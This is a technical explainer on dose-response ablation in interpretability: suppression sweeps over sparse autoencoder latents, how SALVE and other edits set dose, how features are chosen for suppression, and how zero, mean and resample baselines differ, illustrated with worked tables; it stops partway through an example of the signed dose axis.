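# Dose-response ablation: measuring how strongly a classifier depends on one feature

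## What a suppression sweep is

Dose-response ablation estimates how strongly a trained classifier depends on a feature it has learned. An experimenter weakens the feature slightly inside the network, runs a set of test inputs and records the scores and predictions, then repeats this with the feature weakened further each time until none of it is left. This series of runs is called a suppression sweep. Plotting a class's accuracy, score or probability against the amount of weakening gives a suppression curve, and the amount at which the curve falls estimates how much the class relies on the feature. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts.

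### From activations to a prediction

An image classifier turns a picture into one score per class. Nearly all of its layers go into converting pixels into a list of numbers, the activation vector x, and only the last layer turns that list into scores. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, fine-tuned ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, to sort photographs into ten classes such as church, golf ball and petrol pump. Its activation vector has 512 entries. The last layer holds a weight w_ij for every pairing of a class i with an entry j, and a constant b_i, the bias, for each class. It computes

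z_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j + b_i

and z_i is the class's logit, its raw score. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities that sum to one: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Logits of 5, 3 and 1, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so a logit means little without its competitors.

The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The classifier is right while the margin is positive, and the predicted class changes when it drops below zero. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded the margin alongside the true-class logit, the true-class probability and the flip rate, which is the fraction of images whose top class changes after an edit. An edit may lower the true-class logit a lot without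 changing the prediction if the margin was large. It may also change the prediction while the true-class logit is still well above zero, if another class had a logit close to it.

### Features as directions

The individual entries of x are hard to study because one entry often responds to several unrelated patterns, so interpretability researchers look for directions in the space of activations instead. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of entries, such as a large positive weight on entry 3, a small positive weight on entry 40, and a negative weight on entry 101. An image contains a lot of a direction when its activation vector extends far along it. In a sweep, a feature is a direction that some method has learned to treat as one unit.

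The method is usually a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few components. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use a common form of it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, which yields a longer list of numbers called latents. A decoder gives each latent its own direction in the original space, scales that direction by the latent's value and adds the results. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors plus a penalty on the size of the latents, and the penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Sharma's autoencoder turns 768 entries into 8,192 latents and still accounts for 99.8% of the variance in the test activations.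 Flovik's uses a simpler, purely linear encoder, so its latents can be positive or negative.

An experimenter can edit any latent because each one has a decoder direction. Stevens and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier in which one latent might stand for blue plumage. The experimenter could reduce that latent and see whether the predicted species changes.

### Why one ablation is too coarse

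Ablation means removing a part of a network and observing what happens to the output. To ablate a latent, one encodes the activation vector, sets the latent to zero, decodes, and runs the rest of the network on the result. Autoencoders never rebuild activations perfectly, so the rebuilding error would be mixed with the effect of the ablation. Stevens and colleagues compute this error before the edit and add it back afterward. Sharma compares each ablation with a run that encodes and decodes without suppressing anything.

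Researchers intervene on a feature because its activity is a poor guide to its effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-9B complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked latents by a statistic that uses only observed activations and outputs. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example as an illustration after their main analysis, but they also show that such scores do not in general determine even the direction of an intervention's effect.

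A single full ablation, though, is an on/off test, and many different situations can produce the same result. Consider three hypothetical classes, each with one image, and let s be the fraction of the feature removed. Assume that the rival's logit stays constant and that the true class's logit loses its feature's contribution in proportion to s.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
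| True-class logit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Part of it that comes through the feature | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Highest rival logit | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Fraction removed when the prediction flips | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

All three images are misclassified when the feature is fully removed, so an experimenter who ran only that test would record three identical failures. The sweep shows that they fail at different levels of suppression. Class A fails after less than a quarter of the feature is removed, while class B fails only after nearly nine tenths is removed.

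Real experiments show the same problem. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed visual cues in input images. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the patches. A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy with a grid size of 3 but only 28% with a grid size of 6. Burgert and colleagues reasonably treat the two settings as separate tests of global and local shape. They are also two strengths of one operation, and anyone who tested only the milder one would have concluded that shuffling has little effect.

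Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalize the argument in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied language models that judge statements true or false, and placed every possible edit of a neuron on one axis, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = 0 it sits midway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and at λ = −1 it takes its value from the opposite version. Standard ablations, such as setting a neuron to zero or to its average over a dataset, are also points on this axis, but the experimenter doesn't choose λ, which varies from prompt to prompt depending on the data. A single deletion also can't show the shape of the response, because the result looks the same whether another part of the network switches on in response to the deletion or had been responding in proportion all along.

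### Dose, response and the half-effect point

The vocabulary comes from pharmacology, where the dose is the amount of a substance, the response is the measured effect, and the EC50 is the concentration that produces half of the maximum response. For a substance that blocks something, the IC50 is the concentration that inhibits half of it. *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice* distinguishes *potency*, which is how much drug a given effect requires, from *efficacy*, which is how large the effect can get at any concentration. The same distinction applies to features. Light suppression of one feature may already reduce accuracy on a class, but full suppression may never take that accuracy below 70%.

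For a sweep, the counterpart of the half-effect point is α50, the dose at which a class's accuracy falls to 50%. Pharmacologists also use the midpoint between a curve's upper and lower plateaus, which need not be at 50%. *A design approach for bitopic kinase inhibitors* reserves the term EC50 for that midpoint and IC50 for the concentration that halves the response relative to the untreated control. When a class starts near 100% accuracy and ends near zero, all three measures nearly coincide. When it starts at 80%, half the starting accuracy is 40%, so α50 differs from the dose that halves the starting accuracy.

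Toxicologists often count affected organisms rather than measure a graded effect in each one. The probit analysis in *A Comparative Multi-Bioassay Assessment of Tetracycline Mixture Toxicity in Water and Soil*, for example, assumes that tolerance varies across the tested population. Class accuracy is this kind of count. Each image has its own flip dose, the smallest dose at which its predicted class changes, and the accuracy curve steps down as the sweep passes these doses. A logit or a probability, by contrast, is a graded response that one can track in a single image.

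### Where the method comes from

Ablation curves predate sparse autoencoders. To study why some networks generalise and others memorise, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each network's "reliance" on single directions, meaning the activation of one unit or of a linear combination of units. They plotted accuracy against the number of units clamped to zero. They used zero because they had found that clamping units to their average activation did more damage. In a second test, they added random noise of increasing variance to every unit. Networks that had learned shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy sooner in both tests. Among 200 networks that had learned the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

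The horizontal axis in those ablation plots counts ablated units, not how strongly each one is edited, and the curve describes the whole network rather than one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) also measured the effects on individual classes. Removing a single unit could hurt specific classes, and most units mattered to a subset of classes rather than to all equally, although units had only a small advantage over randomly chosen directions in overall accuracy. An average over all classes can therefore hide a dependence that is clear in one class.

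Flovik combined these pieces with learned features in SALVE (Sparse Autoencoder-Latent Vector Editing). SALVE scales down the classifier's last-layer weights by an amount that depends on a chosen latent and a strength α, then tracks every class's accuracy as α grows. Flovik also derived a threshold for individual images, α_crit, which is the smallest α at which the true class's logit, excluding its bias, reaches zero. The paper describes "suppression curves" and never uses the term "dose-response".

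Others have since used graded edits too, some of them borrowing the term "dose-response" from pharmacology. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes suppressing latents in a language model at strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 to locate thresholds in its reasoning. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a network that allocates goods and sets prices. They multiplied one latent at a time by a "dose factor" of 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 and fitted a "dose-response slope" to the change in an economic outcome such as revenue. A factor of 0 removes the latent completely, so it corresponds to s = 1. They counted a latent as a strong responder only if the average outcome moved in the predicted direction with every increase in the factor, which a single ablation could not test.

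### Three things "reliance" can mean

Flovik presents α_crit as a measure of a class's reliance on its dominant feature, the latent with the largest average activation over the class's images. Burgert and colleagues use "reliance" for the accuracy a network keeps when a cue is suppressed. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that "importance" has long covered several different questions, and that specifying one of them requires stating what it would mean for the feature to be irrelevant. "Reliance" needs to be specified in the same way, because in work on suppression it can refer to contribution, fragility or necessity.

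Contribution is how much of a class's score comes through the feature. In the table, it is 90% of the logit for classes A and B and 30% for class C. A feature with zero contribution is irrelevant in this sense, even if it is active on every image of the class. Ahmad and colleagues measured something close to contribution in four language models. Replacing the activations of one or two neurons per model with the values from the opposite statement erased 53% to 57% of the total margin by which the models separated true statements from false ones.

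Fragility is how little suppression it takes to change the prediction. It depends on both the feature's contribution and the class's margin over the next-highest-scoring class, which is why class A flips so much earlier than class B. A class with a smaller contribution can even flip first. Class C gets a third as large a share of its score through the feature as class B does, but it flips earlier because its margin is small. An accuracy curve measures fragility most directly, and estimating contribution from the same curve requires knowing the margins.

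A feature is necessary for a class if the class could not be recognised without it. This claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is about the network as it stands, and the strongest suppression in a sweep tests it. Flovik found a latent that responded to tower-like shapes in images of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches. Flovik attributes this to other church features, such as stained glass and steeples, that let the network recognise churches without the latent. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by suppressing those features too.

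The stronger version concerns any classifier one could have trained. Raskutti and colleagues measure it with risk-based relevance, which is the lowest error achievable without the feature minus the lowest error achievable with it. They contrast this with functional relevance, which depends only on whether a given model's output changes when the feature does. Their features are input variables, but the distinction also applies to learned features. Suppose two features carry identical information and the trained network uses only one. Suppressing that feature severely impairs the network's ability to recognize the class, so its functional relevance is high. Its risk-based relevance is zero, because a network trained without it could use the duplicate. A sweep doesn't retrain the network, so its curve would look the same whether or not the duplicate existed.

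## Choosing the feature to suppress

A suppression curve describes one feature, so the choice of feature limits what the curve can show about a class. SALVE picks the latent with the highest average activation over the class's images. This is quick, but it uses only activations, and a latent can be very active on photographs of churches without adding much to the church score.

### How SALVE finds a dominant feature

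Flovik collects activations just before the last layer. In ResNet-18, these are the 512 outputs of the final average pooling, which summarise the whole image. The second network, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Its activations are the 768 numbers of the class token, an extra element in the sequence that summarises the image.

Flovik then trains the linear autoencoder on these vectors. Let u be the list of latents for an activation vector x, with u_l the value of latent l and D_l its decoder direction. If A holds the activations of all the images, Â the rebuilt versions and U the latents, the training loss is

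L = ‖A − Â‖² + λ₁‖U‖₁

The first term is the rebuilding error and the second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values weighted by λ₁. This penalty favours a few active latents. For example, one latent whose direction has length one and points along an activation pattern of length 5 can rebuild it with a value of 5, whereas two latents at right angles might need values of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The penalty therefore encourages devoting a latent to any pattern that recurs in many images, such as whatever the church photographs have in common.

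Flovik set the penalty λ₁ to 0.001 for ResNet-18 and 0.01 for the transformer, and trained each autoencoder for 1,000 epochs. If the penalty is too small, several latents activate for the same class, and if it is too large, some class-specific latents never activate. A class's dominant feature therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained.

The next step averages the latents over the set C_k of images in class k:

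μ_k = (1/|C_k|) Σ u⁽ⁿ⁾, summed over the images n in C_k

Flovik ranks the latents by the absolute value of their entries in μ_k, and the top one is the dominant feature. Four hypothetical latents on four church images illustrate the ranking.

| Latent | Values on the four images | Mean | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −3, −2, −3, −4 | −3 | 1 |
| Q | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 3 |
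| S | 5, −5, 6, −6 | 0 | 4 |

Latent P ranks first although its values are negative. The sign of a latent in a linear autoencoder is arbitrary, because reversing both the latent and its decoder direction leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. Latent S has the largest values but ranks last, because its positive and negative values cancel. This makes sense for a class-level measurement, because S moves the activations one way on some churches and the opposite way on others, so it cannot support the class consistently. S could still decide the prediction on individual images, but the ranking, which Flovik calls a heuristic, would not show this.

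The ranking also depends on the scale of each latent's values, which is arbitrary because the loss does not fix the lengths of the decoder directions. If one latent's values were half as large and its decoder direction twice as long, the autoencoder would rebuild the same vectors, but the latent would score half as much. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on language models by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction.

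### One latent per class, or one for three classes

On Imagenette, the ten-class dataset used for most of Flovik's results, each class has one latent that is strongly active on average, and that latent is strongly active for hardly any other class. The less active latents often represent smaller parts. In a golf ball photograph, for example, the most active latent responds to the whole ball, the next to its surface texture, and two more to different parts of the golf club. The transformer's latents are similarly class-specific.

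CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, many of them similar. Flovik retrained ResNet-18 on it, reaching about 80% accuracy, and kept the autoencoder's settings unchanged. Some classes still had a latent that was largely specific to them, such as latent 19 for aquarium fish. Latent 4, however, was strongly active for baby, boy and girl. A sweep of latent 4 would measure how much the baby class relies on something it shares with two of the classes it is most likely to be confused with, not what separates babies from girls. The ranking doesn't show this problem because it covers one class at a time and doesn't measure whether a latent is specific to that class.

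Other work also finds that similar classes share features. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a vision transformer, latent overlap is about 0.38 between bowl and plate and 0.39 between beaver and squirrel, but almost zero between unrelated classes.

The type of autoencoder matters too, even on Imagenette. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares four types on activations from DINOv2, another vision transformer. One type, SpaDE, produced latents that identified tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump perfectly. In the other three, many latents tended to activate together. Flovik likewise attributes the sharing seen on CIFAR-100 mainly to the simple linear autoencoder and expects newer types to separate the classes better.

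### Activation is half of a contribution

A feature can be typical of a class's images without mattering to the prediction. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) gives the example of grass in pictures of St Bernards. The grass may be important for describing the network's activations, but the network might recognise the dog just as well without it.

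In SALVE's setting the missing half is easy to write down. The last layer is linear, so apart from the rebuilding error each logit is a sum over latents:

w_i · x ≈ Σ_l u_l (w_i · D_l) + constant

A latent's contribution to the logit of class i is its activation u_l times its alignment w_i · D_l, where w_i is the list of last-layer weights for that class. The alignment is how much the logit rises per unit of activation. Flovik's ranking uses only the activation, so a latent with a mean activation of 3 and an alignment of 0.1 ranks above one with a mean activation of 1 and an alignment of 2, even though the first adds 0.3 to the logit and the second adds 2.

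The alignment is also the gradient of the logit with respect to the latent, so the product is gradient times input. *A Holistic Approach* proves that this estimate of importance is optimal when the features come from a network's second-to-last layer, which is where SALVE takes them. For the margin over a rival class r, w_i becomes w_i − w_r. A latent that raises the baby and girl logits equally then contributes nothing to the margin between them, however active it is.

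On Imagenette the shortcut worked reasonably well. Suppressing the dominant feature brought ResNet-18's accuracy on each class close to zero, which would be unlikely if the top-ranked latents were irrelevant. But Flovik did not repeat the sweep on latents chosen at random or by gradient, so a lower-ranked latent might matter as much or more. A latent can also be active often without mattering much. The tower latent was often active on churches, but suppressing it hardly affected their classification.

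### Why observation does not settle the effect of an intervention

Many selection methods do use the network's output, but only by observing it. They rank latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour across inputs. Guo and colleagues asked whether any such ranking can determine what an intervention will do. They define an intervention's attribution as its first-order effect on the output:

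attribution = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the activation, F(H) is the output, Δ(H) is the edit, and ∇F(H) is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each entry of H. E is the average over inputs.

Their proof that observations cannot in general determine this number, or even its sign, relies on normal inputs showing how F behaves only where activations normally fall. Suppose the second entry of every observed activation is zero. Then F(x) = x₁ and G(x) = x₁ + 5x₂ agree on all the data, so any correlation, significance test or class average is the same for both. But adding 1 to the second entry leaves F unchanged and raises G by 5. The same problem arises whenever the average edit is not a combination of differences between observed activations, unless functions like G can be ruled out in advance. In their own experiments, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside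 those combinations, partly because they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven.

SALVE has an advantage here. Imagenette has over a thousand images per class, in principle enough for the activations to vary in all 512 dimensions. Because the last layer is known to be linear, a regression of the logits on the activations could recover its weights. However, Flovik's ranking doesn't use the logits, so it doesn't benefit from this advantage.

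Guo and colleagues then measured how much the distinction matters in four language models, each with a public sparse autoencoder at one layer. The tasks ranged from naming capitals to subtracting two-digit numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They zeroed one latent at a time and compared the actual change in the output with two predictions. One used the gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt. The other used a linear probe, which regresses the output on the latent's score at the prompt's final position.

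| Model | Latents | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, and the sign percentages leave out ablations that had no effect.

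The probe does worse than a coin toss because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive at the final position, even if it is active earlier in the prompt. An image classifier that pools everything into one vector doesn't have this problem. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes that average over all prompt positions, which are a fairer comparison for SALVE. These rarely predicted no change, but the change they implied still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and on what the probe averaged.

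Their analysis of the causes also suggests which part of the gap would carry over to images. Part of it arises because a language model's sensitivity to a latent differs from prompt to prompt. With a linear last layer and a logit as the output, the sensitivity is constant, so this part disappears. Confounding between latents would remain. If a sky latent is active whenever a steeple latent is, a probe may attribute the steeple latent's effect to the sky latent, even though suppressing the sky latent would change little.

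The evidence against class averages in particular is weaker. In a comparison designed after they saw their main results, Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and zeroed them on others. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than sets chosen by class-mean difference in 24. Class-mean difference is the statistic closest to Flovik's, although it compares two groups of prompts instead of averaging over one. Attribution's advantage over it was negligible on Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference between the two was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

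### A flat curve may only reflect the choice

If the experimenter picks a latent that contributes little, the curve stays flat however strongly they suppress it. A flat curve shows that the classifier can still recognize the class without this latent while the rest of the network is intact. It doesn't show that recognition of the class is robust, or that suppressing a different feature wouldn't impair it.

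Sharma tested eight latents from an aircraft classifier, chosen because they were visually interpretable and covered a range of aircraft parts. Three looked ideal for a class-level test because the 50 image patches that most activated each one all came from a single aircraft family (the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8). Zeroing any one of the eight everywhere in the image changed no predictions and lowered the true-class logit by only 0.098 on average. Blurring the image around the patches where the latents were most active lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, while blurring random regions of the same size changed 4.5% of predictions. The classifier therefore depended on those regions but not much on any individual latent, and Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several latents. The two tests aren't equivalent, since blurring also removes whatever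 else is in the region, but a sweep of any of these latents would almost certainly have been flat.

A null result can also come from an edit in the wrong direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network in which a learned latent pointed opposite to the true feature. Increasing the latent pushed the output into a range that the network sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. This mistake is easy to make with signed latents like SALVE's. When Flovik suppresses a latent by adding a vector to the activations, the vector's direction depends on the sign of the latent's class average.

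### Selecting by gradient on held-out images

For a classifier like Flovik's, gradient selection takes little extra work. The experimenter reserves some of the class's images for the sweep. On the rest, the experimenter computes u_l (w_i − w_r) · D_l for every latent, where r is the strongest rival on each image, and averages each latent's values across images. Removing the latent with the largest positive average should reduce the margin most. The largest of many noisy averages is partly due to chance, so a curve drawn from the selection images would tend to exaggerate how much the class relies on that latent.

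*ConSim* (2025), which evaluates explanations of classifiers, also multiplies activations by gradients, but it takes the maximum rather than the average over the inputs that the model assigns to a class. A maximum can favour a latent that is decisive for one unusual image, which would be a poor basis for a curve that describes the whole class.

The gradient should also match the edit. The product above predicts the effect of setting a latent to zero, whereas SALVE rescales the last layer's weights. The relevant gradient for that edit is the rate at which the logit starts to fall as α increases. Flovik calculates this rate but uses it only after choosing the feature, to derive α_crit.

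Deeper in a network, a gradient is reliable only for small changes. Guo and colleagues tested how often attribution identified the candidate latent with the largest steering response per unit of steering. It was right in all 28 model-task combinations when the steering was one standard deviation of the latent's normal variation, in 16 when the steering equalled the latent's highest observed activation, and in 5 at five times that activation. Random choice would be right in about 3. Since a sweep continues until the feature is gone, it makes sense to run it on several top candidates.

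*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates equally large groups of features chosen by a probe, by gradient and at random. A sweep can use the same controls to help interpret its result. If suppressing the most active latent gives a flat curve but suppressing the one chosen by gradient gives a steep curve, the class depends on a learned feature that the activation ranking missed. If both curves are flat, the evidence may be spread over many latents, and the experimenter can suppress related latents together, as Sharma proposes.

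## Setting the strength of the intervention

The unit of dose depends on the operator, the formula that turns the original activations into the edited ones. An experimenter can subtract part of a feature, move the activations a fixed distance in the direction opposite to it, shrink the classifier weights that read it, or replace its value with another. Any of these can severely reduce a class's accuracy, but a dose of 1 means something different for each, and not all of them have a dose that removes the feature and nothing else.

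### Subtracting a fraction of the feature

The autoencoder splits an activation vector into one term per latent, a constant d and the rebuilding error e:

x = Σ_k u_k D_k + d + e

Multiplying latent l by 1 − s and leaving everything else alone, including the error, gives

x′ = x − s·u_l·D_l

At s = 0 nothing changes, and at s = 1 the latent's contribution is fully removed. At s = 2 the contribution has its original size but the opposite sign. Doses above 1 are therefore excess doses, which insert the feature's opposite.

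If a linear layer follows, the logit of class i changes by −s·u_l·(w_i · D_l). This change is linear in s, and its slope depends on how active the latent is in that image. If the latent is zero in an image, the logits stay the same at every dose.

The scale of a latent's values is arbitrary. It affects Flovik's ranking but not s, because the edit depends only on the product u_l·D_l. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) subtracts whole contributions from the activations of two vision encoders, and chose this edit because it "has no strength to tune". *Decodability is Not Causality* uses the same formula at s = 1 for several latents at once. A sweep also tests intermediate values of s.

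Complete removal (s = 1) subtracts the latent's whole contribution, but the edited vector may still contain information about the feature. If the encoder is linear, with weights E_l for latent l, encoding the edited vector again gives u_l(1 − s·E_l · D_l). This is zero at s = 1 only if E_l · D_l equals 1, which Flovik's training loss does not enforce. Other latents may also carry overlapping evidence, which the subtraction does not remove.

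### Steering by a fixed amount

Steering adds the same vector to every image's activations. Flovik used it as a comparison for SALVE, in the form

x′ = x − β·sign(μ_k,l)·D_l

where μ_k,l is the latent's average over the class and β is zero or more. The sign makes the push go against the latent's usual direction.

The logit now changes by −β·sign(μ_k,l)·(w_i · D_l), which is the same for every image. The order in which church images fail therefore depends only on their original scores, and the curve cannot show which of them contained the feature. The full dose, β = |u_l|, differs between images. At β = 3, an image whose latent was 3 loses the feature, one at 6 keeps half of it, and one at 0 ends up at −3, a value that may rarely occur in the network.

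### SALVE's weight edit

SALVE leaves the activations alone and edits the last layer:

w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

Here c_j is the j-th entry of the decoder direction D_l. The maximum stops a weight at zero, so it never changes sign. The logit of class i changes by

−Σ_j w_ij x_j · min(1, α|c_j|)

This expression does not include the latent's activation u_l. The decoder direction determines which entries of x lose influence, and they lose it regardless of where their signal came from. The factor also doesn't depend on i, so the edit weakens the weights for every class in the same way. Scaling each x_j by its factor and keeping the original weights would give identical logits. Flovik values the weight edit because it is permanent, which matters for deploying an edited model but doesn't affect the measurement.

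A small example shows how much the operators can differ. The activation vector has three entries, and the church weights are (2, 1, 1). The feature under test points along (0.8, 0.6, 0), and another feature points along (0.6, 0, 0.8). Image A contains 5 units of the tested feature and nothing else, so x = (4, 3, 0). Image B contains 5 units of the other feature and nothing else, so x = (3, 0, 4).

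| Edit | Church logit, image A | Church logit, image B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 |
| Subtraction, s = 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Subtraction, s = 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Steering, β = 5 | 0 | −1 |
| SALVE, α = 0.5 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| SALVE, α = 1 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| SALVE, α = 2 | 0 | 4 |

Image B doesn't contain the tested feature, and subtraction doesn't change its score. SALVE removes more than half of that score because both features write to the first entry.

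The absolute value in |c_j| can make the two edits change the logit in opposite directions. Suppose the feature lowers entry j from 3 to 1, and the church weight on that entry is −1. The feature then raises the church logit by 2, because the entry contributes −1 instead of −3. Subtracting the feature restores the entry to 3 and lowers the logit by 2. SALVE instead shrinks the negative weight toward zero, which raises the logit. Flovik takes the absolute value to preserve the signs of the classifier's weights, which it does, but the edit then no longer reverses what the feature did to each entry.

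No value of α corresponds to s = 1. Entry j stops contributing at α = 1/|c_j|, so each of ResNet-18's 512 entries has its own threshold. A trained decoder direction will rarely contain exact zeros, so a large enough α erases every entry. All the logits then shrink to their biases, and every image receives the same prediction. Well before that point, the effect of α reflects general damage to the classifier more than dependence on the feature.

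In Flovik's Imagenette experiment, the other classes kept high accuracy, so the sweep appears to have stayed within a useful range. On CIFAR-100, the other classes drifted at higher α. Flovik attributes the drift to poorly separated features, which probably contributed, but the formula implies some drift at high α in any case.

Flovik prefers the weight edit to steering because the weight edit's effect depends on the individual image. That is a fair point against steering, but the effect of subtraction also depends on the image, through the latent itself. Subtraction is better suited to estimating reliance on a feature, though Flovik did not test it. Steering and SALVE work differently but produced similar accuracy curves for the ten Imagenette classes, so similar curves are weak evidence that two edits do the same thing inside the network.

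### Equal doses of different edits

Because s, β and α have different units, comparing two operators at "the same strength" requires deciding what to hold equal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that this decision affects the result. They edited groups of latents in language models, giving a sentence with a singular subject the latent values of its plural counterpart, or the reverse, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". Two methods of computing the latent values used the same decoder directions but gave edits of different sizes, and the researchers rescaled one edit to match the other.

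On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the reference edit switched 175 decisions. An alternative edit of the same total length missed 11 of those switches and added one other. When Zhang and colleagues instead matched the edits by how far they moved the model's output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, every decision was the same as under the reference edit. On 24 inputs testing "himself" against "herself", however, matching the edit's length separately at each word position came closest to the reference.

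Matching by output requires the outputs of the same inputs being evaluated, and Zhang and colleagues treat it only as a diagnostic. In a suppression sweep it would be close to circular. The curve is supposed to show how much the output changes at each dose, so choosing doses that change the output equally would make two curves agree partly by construction.

### What to put in the feature's place

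Subtraction drives the latent to zero. A more general edit drives it to a baseline r:

x′ = x + s(r − u_l)·D_l

With r = 0, this reduces to subtraction. Mean ablation sets r to the latent's average over a reference set, and resample ablation sets it to the latent's value on another randomly drawn input. Guo and colleagues write their zero and mean ablations in this form, at full dose and with the reconstruction error kept. For every baseline, s = 1 fully replaces the latent's value with r, and s > 1 overshoots r.

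Zero and mean ablation give different results when a latent is active almost everywhere. Suppose a latent equals 10 on churches and 9 on the other nine classes, and each unit adds 1 to the church logit and nothing to the other logits. Its average over a balanced set is 9.1. Suppose also that a church photograph has a church logit of 12 and that the highest logit for any other class is 7.

| Baseline | Change in latent | Church logit | Prediction |
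|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 2 | Rival |
| Mean | −0.9 | 11.1 | Church |

The class depends heavily on the latent under zero ablation and hardly at all under mean ablation. Both results are correct, but they measure different quantities. Zero ablation removes the latent's whole contribution, while mean ablation removes only what distinguishes this image from the average one. The latent contributes ten points to the church score, but nine of them are present on every image and could be moved into the church bias without changing any prediction. On images where the latent is inactive, zero ablation has no effect, but mean ablation adds some of the feature.

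The reference set matters as much as the choice of the mean. If the set contains only churches, the average is the typical church value of 10, and replacing the latent with that average changes almost nothing. A sweep of one class therefore needs an average over all classes.

Results from language models are consistent with this. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation of selected units. The two losses correlate at 0.988 or higher in five models whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation is 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often differ clearly from zero. More generally, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not guaranteed to be a neutral value for a component.

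The choice of baseline can also determine whether there is a finding at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits, which are small sets of components that can perform a task by themselves. Under resample ablation, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model on the band of inputs they came from. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model. Under zero ablation, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a more stable result for factual recall in GPT-2 small. The first layer's feed-forward block ranked first under both zero and mean ablation, although the size of the measured effects depended on the method. Because a suppression curve records effect sizes, it can change with the baseline even when the ranking does not.

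This problem affects sparse latents less than ordinary neurons, because sparse latents are close to zero on most inputs. A latent that equals 3 on churches and 0 on the other nine classes has an average of 0.3 across the ten equally weighted classes, so on churches mean ablation removes 2.7 and zero ablation removes 3. For a latent like this, zero is a sensible default. Computing the average beforehand takes one line of code and shows whether the choice between zero and the mean matters.

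### The signed dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues avoid choosing a general baseline by giving every input a partner. In their experiments the partner of a true statement is a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on the statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The dose λ sets the activation to

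a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

The original activation is at λ = 1, the partner's activation is at λ = −1, and doses below −1 overshoot it. In the replacement formula, the baseline r is the partner's value and s = (1 − λ)/2, so s = 0.5 removes the difference between the two statements and s = 1 reverses it.

Solving for λ shows where any other edit falls on the axis. Setting the neuron to a value v amounts to the dose

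λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Zero ablation is therefore a dose of 2m/Δ, and mean ablation is a dose of 2(m − ā)/Δ, where ā is the average over the dataset. Two hypothetical pairs, with ā = 3, show how widely these doses can vary.

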